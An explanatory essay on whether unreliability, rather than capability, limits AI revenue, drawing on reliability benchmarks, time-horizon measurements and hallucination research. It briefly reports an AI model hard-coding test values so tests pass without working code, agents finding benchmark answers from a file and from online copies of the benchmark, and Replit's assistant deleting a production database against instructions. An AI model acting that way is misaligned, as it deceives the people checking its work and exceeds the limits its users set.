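# Is unreliability, rather than capability, the main limit on AI revenue?

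## What does it mean to say that unreliability limits AI revenue?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large models, by subscription or metered use, to people and businesses that use them to write code, answer customers and read documents. The models can do many of these tasks, yet businesses still keep much of this work for their own staff. One explanation is that the models lack the necessary abilities. Other possible reasons are cost, law, and the labour of fitting a new system into old ones. Unreliability is another possible explanation. If a model fails so often or so unpredictably that a business has to check everything it produces, the business saves little by using it.

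If that explanation is right, customers who pay for dependable models would also be paying for some of the work that makes models safer, which people often treat as purely a cost to the developer.

### Capability and reliability

*Capability* is what a model can do in at least some attempts at a task. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it performs such tasks, including when inputs vary, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Much of the argument concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. An agent's mistake can be harder to catch in time than a chatbot's, because the agent may have already issued a refund or deleted a file before anyone sees the error.

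Suppose a firm tries two agents on ten tasks, several times each, and both succeed in 80% of attempts. The steady agent solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Because their average scores are identical, researchers distinguish them with two other measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For the steady agent, both are 0.80 however many attempts it makes. For the erratic agent, pass^5 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33, and pass@5 is 1 minus 0.2 to the fifth power, which is above 0.99.

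*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, measures the same difference with a single score. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
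|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

After a short trial, the firm can give the steady agent a fixed job of eight tasks, keep the other two for a person, and stop checking the agent's work. A trial of the erratic agent can't show which outputs need checking, because any of them may be the one in five that is wrong. The firm must either check them all or accept the failures. Its *oversight cost* is what it spends on checking, correcting and supervising. But if a cheap automatic test can tell good output from bad, the firm can run the erratic agent five times, keep an attempt that passes, and get nearly all ten tasks done. The steady agent would still fail the same two tasks however often the firm ran it.

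Repeatability is only part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields: consistency across identical runs, robustness when wording or data formats change, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence tells the user when to trust it), and safety (meaning only that failures do limited harm). They illustrate safety with two file-management agents that a manager would not treat as interchangeable, although each is 80% accurate. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact, is a failure of predictability as well as of accuracy, because nothing in the way it is stated warns the reader.

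Some familiar measures mix capability with reliability. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%. Most people read it as a measure of capability, but it also depends on how much reliability the chosen rate requires.

Server uptime is a separate matter, which Rabanser and colleagues exclude because it depends on the infrastructure that serves the model. A service can answer every request for a year and still get a fifth of them wrong. The two are easy to confuse because engineers count "nines" for both: 99.9% is three nines, whether of uptime or of correct results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by VentureBeat, calls a demo that works 90% of the time "just the first nine" and thinks each further nine takes the same amount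 of work. Long tasks need those extra nines because errors compound. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 90% of the time and no errors are corrected, the whole task succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

### When a constraint binds

A limit is a *binding constraint* if relaxing it slightly, with everything else fixed, would raise revenue. A developer's revenue can be written as R(c, r), where c is capability and r is reliability. We can then compare R(c, r + Δr), revenue after a gain in reliability alone, with R(c + Δc, r), revenue after a gain in capability alone. If both exceed current revenue, both constraints bind, and the main one is whichever would raise revenue more if relaxed.

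A buyer who hands over a task only if the agent gets it right every time would pay nothing for the erratic agent's work. If that agent became consistent on the ten tasks it can already do, the buyer would pay for all ten. If it instead learned an eleventh task that it solved four times in five, the buyer would still pay nothing. The steady agent is already consistent, so only a new ability would increase its revenue.

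The comparison needs a common unit, since there is no obvious way to weigh a gain in consistency against a new skill. Cost is probably the fairest choice, which means comparing how much revenue a developer would gain by spending the same research budget on consistency or on new skills. Outsiders cannot run that experiment, so they have to argue from indirect evidence.

The effect of better reliability on revenue is even harder to estimate because customers have different thresholds. Amazon says automation becomes useful to enterprises above 90% reliability. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanied the Princeton study, suggests that accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. Improving a model from 92% to 95% won't win a customer who requires 99%, but it may win others, so the effect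 of a small improvement depends on how many customers have thresholds just above the current level.

The main limit on revenue also differs by task. Programmers review a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with the wide adoption of such tools despite their imperfect reliability. A more capable coding assistant may well sell better than a more consistent one. A brainstorming tool is worse if it consistently gives the same ideas. But an agent that issues refunds without supervision may be unusable if it succeeds only nine times in ten. If no model ever completes a task, capability is the limit. If a model does the task almost perfectly but the law requires a human signature, neither capability nor reliability is the limit.

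Tolerance for error varies just as widely. Amazon reports that its compliance team's agents handle 2 billion transactions a day with 96% accuracy. If that is a rate per transaction, the agents get about 80 million wrong every day. Amazon still presents the system as a success. A claim about total AI revenue therefore covers very different tasks, each weighted by what buyers would pay for it.

That sum is the developers' revenue, which can differ from their customers' returns. Rohit Prasad, speaking as Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), described a gap between enterprises' AI deployments and their real returns, according to Constellation Research's *AWS' practical AI agent pitch to CxOs*. A company that buys ten thousand subscriptions and saves nothing still adds to the developer's revenue, at least until renewal. Another may save a great deal using a service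 so cheap that it adds little to the developer's revenue. Unreliability can even raise revenue for a while. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers meter use) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. The customer cannot plan a budget around that, but under metered pricing the developer collects fifty times as much for the second run. Disappointing returns are therefore weak evidence about current revenue, though somewhat better evidence about future revenue.

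### Reliability, controllability and alignment

*Alignment* means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. *Controllability* is how far users and developers can direct, restrict, correct and stop a model. Both overlap with reliability. For example, when the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, a customer could fairly have called the assistant unreliable, hard to control, or misaligned.

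An agent can also have some of these properties without the others. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with the user's intent. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that models sometimes find out what value a software test looks for and write it into the code, so that the test passes but the program does not work. An agent that did this on every run would be consistent but misaligned. Conversely, an agent may aim at exactly what the user wants but fail one time in five, or obey every restriction and stop on command but make arithmetic mistakes.

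The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The wiki of the forum LessWrong also includes developers' time and computing power. A *negative alignment tax* means that alignment work makes a system more useful or profitable.

### Who makes the claim

Strictly, the claim is that AI developers would increase their revenue more by improving reliability than by spending the same amount on improving capability, given the present levels of each. Its best-known proponents state the claim more loosely.

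Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an early version of this claim in March 2023. Patel asked him what the reason would be if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought that outcome unlikely, but said that if he had to pick a reason, it would be reliability, because people would still have to "look over the answers and double-check everything". His answer was a guess about that hypothetical future, not an explanation of AI revenue in 2023.

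Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, went further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they call the "capability-reliability gap" a major barrier to building useful agents (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Their 2026 essay with Stephan Rabanser is more guarded. They expect reliability to remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately, but they say only that the gap "could be one reason" AI has not had rapid effects on the labour market, and not the only one.

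Bryan Silverthorn, who leads Amazon's AGI Lab, makes the claim most bluntly. He says the question is "not whether AI agents are capable enough" but whether businesses can rely on them enough to trust them with real processes. Amazon published his remark in an article promoting Nova Act, its agent-building service, which it markets as reliable. In *From Demo to Production* (2026), a webinar announcement, the research firm Gartner also blames inconsistent performance for limiting adoption. Karpathy gave a vaguer answer when Patel asked him in October 2025 what stood between the agents of that time and really useful ones. He said "Actually making it work", which covers much besides reliability.

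The phrase "binding constraint" entered this discussion through a news summary, *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (Ellison, 2026), which said that both Silverthorn and the Princeton group consider reliability the binding constraint. Silverthorn's remark comes close to that view, but the Princeton group's phrase "one reason" does not. All of these people speak of economic value, adoption or trust, so applying their claims to developers' revenue is a further inference.

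Douglas once said that software agents were held back by the lack of extra nines of reliability. In 2025 he told Patel that he had probably been wrong, and pointed instead to missing context and the scope of tasks, especially those that need changes across many files or a lot of exploration. In the same conversation, his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken still thought the lack of nines was holding agents back.

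### Is reliability just more capability?

The main contrary view is that reliability is part of capability, so the two can't be compared as separate limits. When Patel suggested that models might turn out technologically mature but not reliable enough, Sutskever replied that "not reliable means not technologically mature". On this view, a model that succeeds at a task four times in five has not quite learned it, and the solution is a better model.

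Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model that is always right is also reliable, because it is consistent and can truthfully express complete confidence every time. But they argue that two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the steady and the erratic agent do, and that a model with a high benchmark score can fail when a user rephrases the request. Capability and reliability are therefore distinct, but whether they need separate work is still open, because the same training might improve both.

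The disagreement is partly about what "capability" means. The Princeton researchers equate it with average accuracy and design their reliability metrics so that higher accuracy does not automatically raise the scores. If capability instead means succeeding in at least some attempts, then raising the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to 100% on its ten tasks improves only its reliability, although a benchmark would record the change as a gain in capability.

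Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raises the same problem in practice. Patel cited a Tsinghua University paper that found that a base model, given enough tries, answers questions as well as a version that has had this training. If so, the training mostly makes success more likely on problems the model could already solve. Douglas doubted that the result would hold if the training used more computing power, and noted that reinforcement learning had taught Go programs things no human player knew. Bricken observed that a monkey with a typewriter eventually produces Shakespeare, so steering a model towards sensible actions is itself a matter of reliability. His example also shows why pass@k is meaningful only for a modest k, since nearly any system looks capable with enough attempts.

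In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that was reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but slow and expensive because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", since he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could produce such an agent without new innovations. If one existed, developers could buy reliability much as they buy capability, and the case for treating it as a separate research problem would be far weaker. Even so, customers might have held back their money until the agent arrived.

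## Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Whether reliability has kept pace with capability depends on how reliability is measured. Agents now succeed on every attempt at many more tasks than they did two years ago, largely because they complete more tasks overall. When researchers adjust for that overall gain, the improvement in reliability is much smaller, and in some respects close to zero.

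### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. They used 165 of these questions. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes or cancels bookings, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's group used only the remaining 26.

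Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a developer allowed it, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Even then runs can differ, because of rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers. The group also disturbed the tasks in three ways:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce.
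- A program hit a fifth of the agents' tool calls with faults such as time-outs and server errors.
- Another program changed date formats, field names and the layout of data.

After each task the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the logs for broken rules. These tests yield twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
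|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent passes a task on every run or fails it on every run |
| | Action mix | It uses the same types of action each time |
| | Action order | It takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Its cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats and field names change |
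| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when a user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks none of the rules set for it |
| | Harm severity | When it does break one, the damage is small |

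The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average score.

Outcome consistency is the measure that matters most for judging whether reliability has kept pace with capability. It is based on the variance of an agent's results on a task. If the agent passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that always passes scores 1, one that passes four runs in five scores 0.36, and one that passes three in five scores 0.04.

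Subtracting the score from 1 and halving the result gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. At p = 0.8, the score is 0.36, so that chance is (1 − 0.36)/2, or 32%. With only a few runs per task, this calculation slightly understates that chance.

The preprint by Rabanser and colleagues, which covered 14 models, gave consistency figures that were too low. Its formula overstated the variance, so any task with mixed results scored zero. While revising the study, the group also found that some agents could get GAIA's answers, either from a file they had access to or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. The group blocked both sources before producing the final results.

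### What improved and what didn't

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily and overall reliability rose a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, covers the same 15 agents as the final paper, so it includes nothing released after May 2026. According to its notes on the latest additions, every new model brought a clear jump in accuracy, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

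The pattern is easier to see in individual models. The table's OpenAI scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its Google scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. GPT-5.2 here is the version without extended reasoning.

| | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% to 79.5% | 52.5% to 76.2% |
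| Overall reliability | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.75 to 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.86 |

Comparing raw gains is misleading because the reliability scores started much closer to their maximum than accuracy did. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap that each upgrade closed. Google's upgrade removed half of the errors on GAIA but only about 18% of the shortfall in reliability. OpenAI's results on τ-bench were much closer, with 48% of the errors and 42% of the reliability shortfall removed. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task is worth nearly four points of accuracy, so a small difference between two models means little.

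Calibration improved most clearly. Older models reported high confidence on tasks they failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, is much closer to their actual success rates. A model that claims 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, scored 0.52 on τ-bench. For most models on that benchmark, accepting only high-confidence results would have improved accuracy no more than accepting results at random. On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models.

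Rule-following improved a great deal. The rules on τ-bench include checking a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that this model, from March 2024, followed all of them in 36% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 94%. Violations became rarer but not much milder. On a harm score where higher means milder, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.30 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.40. That puts GPT-5.5's average violation between medium and high severity, though the average is based on very few cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

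Agents were already robust in most respects, and usually coped with time-outs, server errors and renamed fields. Oddly, many coped less well with reworded requests. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when requests were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm to a τ-bench airline agent because it has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a GAIA agent that misreads a question may run an entirely different web search.

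The study finds the least progress in consistency. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Outcome consistency also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on τ-bench, but Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a score of only 0.60. At 0.60, two runs on the same question have different outcomes at least one time in five.

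Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety improved, while consistency and discrimination did not, because developers' training targeted only the first two. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the results without information about how the companies trained their models, and consistency may simply be harder to improve.

### How much of the lag comes from the scoring?

Because the Princeton metrics give no credit for accuracy itself, an agent can score well by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku passed 20.5% of its τ-bench attempts and still scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, only slightly below GPT-5.2, which passed three times as many. On GAIA, one agent has an overall reliability score of 0.82, even though its 25.7% accuracy is too low for anyone to hire it for that work. GPT-5.5 has a lower reliability score, 0.79, with 62.8% accuracy.

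The formula also makes consistency fall before it rises as a model improves at a task. If a model's chance of passing a task goes from 10% to 50%, then 90%, its consistency on that task goes from 0.64 to 0 and back to 0.64. A model learning new tasks will therefore look less consistent for a while, even if it never gets worse at anything.

The leaderboard fits this account fairly well. Averaged over both benchmarks, the weakest agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four best, all above 74%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models are probably also consistent partly because they fail the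 same tasks repeatedly.

Averaging can also understate improvement in the consistency of outcomes. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency on GAIA rose by 0.10, but the scores for action mix and action order fell by 0.06 and 0.10, and the combined consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. Someone who has to audit an agent's work may well care about the order of its steps. For a customer who only wants the right answer every time, the improvement was larger than the combined score suggests.

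A better measure for such a customer is the share of tasks that an agent would pass twice in a row. This equals the accuracy minus half the chance that two runs disagree, so it can be estimated from the published figures. On τ-bench, it is about 55% for GPT-5.2 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, a gain of 20 points, compared with 19 for accuracy. By this measure, reliability kept pace with capability, even though outcome consistency barely changed.

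Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. An agent that confidently gets a task right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.8% on the original 50 airline tasks to 71.8% on the 26 verified tasks, and its calibration score rose from 0.56 to 0.77.

The lag is still real. Neither steady failure nor averaging explains the near-chance discrimination scores, and a drop in accuracy after a harmless rewording is a defect at any level of skill. But "small improvements in reliability" describes a composite of several quite different measures, some of which improved a lot.

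### Does capability bring reliability with it?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that today's models are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, which makes the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway "practically vacuous" for now. They expect models to keep falling short because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

The second half of that reply is weaker than the first. Benchmarks get harder with every generation of models, but a task such as applying an airline's refund policy does not. On a fixed set of tasks, rising accuracy reduces how inconsistent an agent can be, well before it reaches perfection. If an agent's average accuracy is a, the chance that two runs of a task disagree, with one succeeding and the other failing, is at most 2a(1 − a). At 80% accuracy the limit is 32%, so two equally accurate agents can differ widely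 in consistency. At 95% the limit is 9.5%, and at 99% it is 2%. Enough capability would satisfy a buyer who can tolerate one error in fifty, but not one who needs 99.9%.

More capable models also tend to be more reliable. The six agents with the highest overall reliability on Princeton's leaderboard are the six with the highest accuracy, though not in the same order. Across all 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation comes from how reliability is scored, because an overconfident model is penalised less when it is right more often. Even so, the correlation is in some tension with the paper's statement that all four dimensions are "independent of raw capability". The dimensions are defined separately from capability, but a buyer who chose the most accurate model would usually get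 one of the more reliable ones.

Some of what looks like reliability is skill. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working for a simulated computer-parts shop. Several searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it as one word, and told the customer that the shop did not stock that brand's cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way. That took the ability to notice a problem and work around it, though a tester could record it as robustness to data formats.

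The objection is weakest for discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more accurate on GAIA than its predecessor but slightly worse at discrimination. A business that wants agents to flag their own likely mistakes cannot count on the next, more accurate model to do so.

### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

Reliability engineers use a stricter definition than any of these: the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues decline to apply it to agents because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. Time horizons come closest to this definition, since they relate the chance of success to the length of a task.

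The simplest model assumes that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in 2025 and compared it to radioactive decay, with the agent's 50% horizon, H, as the half-life. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by H, so the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H). The horizon at any success rate q is H × ln q / ln 0.5.

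| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

The drop is so steep because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that makes a fatal error on 1% of its steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, an 80% chance of completing 22, and a 99% chance of completing just one. Beyond that point, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length of the task by about ten. A model that can do a day's work half the time may therefore be reliable enough for only a few minutes of unchecked work.

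In this model reliability can't fall behind capability, because a single number, the failure rate, determines both. Halving that rate doubles every horizon, so the horizons for higher success rates trail the 50% horizon by a constant delay. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches the current 50% horizon after about a year, and the 99% horizon after about three and a half years. A developer would only need to wait for these gains, without working on reliability separately.

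METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures horizons by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, running models on the same tasks, and fitting a curve of each model's success rate against the time people took. When it introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By this measure, reliability had kept pace with capability. The matching growth rates fit the constant-rate model, but METR's 80% horizons were only about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, while the constant-rate model predicts a third.

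The assumption of a constant failure rate fit less well later that year. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from the same month. But Opus 4.5 had the shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes against 32. A constant failure rate would have given it about 93 minutes. The margins of error were wide and newer models have replaced both, so this pair cannot establish a trend, but it does show that a 50% horizon can rise sharply without the 80% horizon rising.

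One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour on half of its tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then 1.8 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a third. Failures on the hard tasks come early and shorten the 80% horizon, while the easy tasks keep the overall success rate above half for much longer. An agent that gets better at catching its own mistakes would also break the assumption, since the errors it caught would no longer end the task.

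METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how consistently an agent performs the same task, which matters to a buyer. The curve looks the same for a steady agent and an erratic one, and telling them apart requires running the same task repeatedly.

### Repeated runs in 2026

The largest recent test of this kind comes from Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* covers 75,172 graded attempts by 18 models at private tasks in seven areas of business. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, came first with a pass^5 of 52%, the share of tasks on which it succeeded five times out of five. Other GPT and Claude models followed in the high 40s. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%.

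These are low figures for work that Toloka calls routine, but pass^5 can't separate reliability from capability. An agent would score 52% if it always passed 52% of the tasks and never passed the rest, or if it passed every task about 88% of the time (0.877 to the fifth power is about 0.52). The leaderboard also has no earlier results on the same tasks, so it shows how reliable agents were in 2026 but not how quickly they have improved.

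Ordinary completion rates leave the same doubt. In December 2025, Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI gave models 150 customer-support tasks in the simulated shop. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Weaker models misused tools and planned badly, while stronger ones mostly failed to draw obvious inferences from what a customer had written. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the limits businesses place on agents "reflect genuine capability limitations". Their evidence does point to missing skills, but they report how often models completed tasks, not whether a model that failed a task would fail it again. Some of the failures may therefore have been on tasks the model could complete on another attempt.

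The same model can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it, so a business may see unreliability that no laboratory test of the model would have found. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to these hosts, runs *τ²-Bench* to compare the hosts more than the models. In its results on 20 November 2026, the top score on the airline tasks was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1.

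## Which failures do businesses meet, and what causes them?

Businesses that use AI models run into three main kinds of failure. Models state falsehoods as fact, behave differently from one run or version to the next, and ignore or exceed their instructions. These failures have different causes, and some are much easier to prevent than others.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. It argues that the first stage of training makes models produce plausible falsehoods, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing.

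In that first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can't work out one that is missing from its training text. It still supplies a date because it has learned that one usually follows "was born on".

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing how often a model produces invalid statements with how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid, on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any model can act as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a model's error rate in producing statements is at least twice its error rate in judging them, minus two correction terms that are small for facts such as birthdays. A model that can't tell real birthdays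 from false ones must therefore invent some. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem.

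This result applies to models that have only been pretrained. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer. Developers could use later training to teach them to decline.

Most benchmarks discourage models from admitting uncertainty. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

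They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model answers with probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

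| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large.

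In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high benchmark score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty level.

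In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough, because they overestimated their chance of being right. Developers would therefore have to train models to judge their chances better, as well as tell them the penalty for errors. The study shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes, because it did not examine how any company trains its models.

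### How often current models hallucinate

Tests of hallucination count different things, so there is no single hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses. A rate of 11% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part.

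On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm's net score is right answers minus wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
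| Right answers | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is far more useful to a business that loses three times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one. Argon's net score was no higher than Fable's despite its 4%, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

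Developers still trade honesty for accuracy, or at least accept the trade. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points as a share of all questions, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only the rise in right answers.

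Recalling a fact is easier than giving detailed advice with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. Another AI model then looked up the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. For programming, it checked whole answers for packages and functions that don't exist. Web search lowered the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

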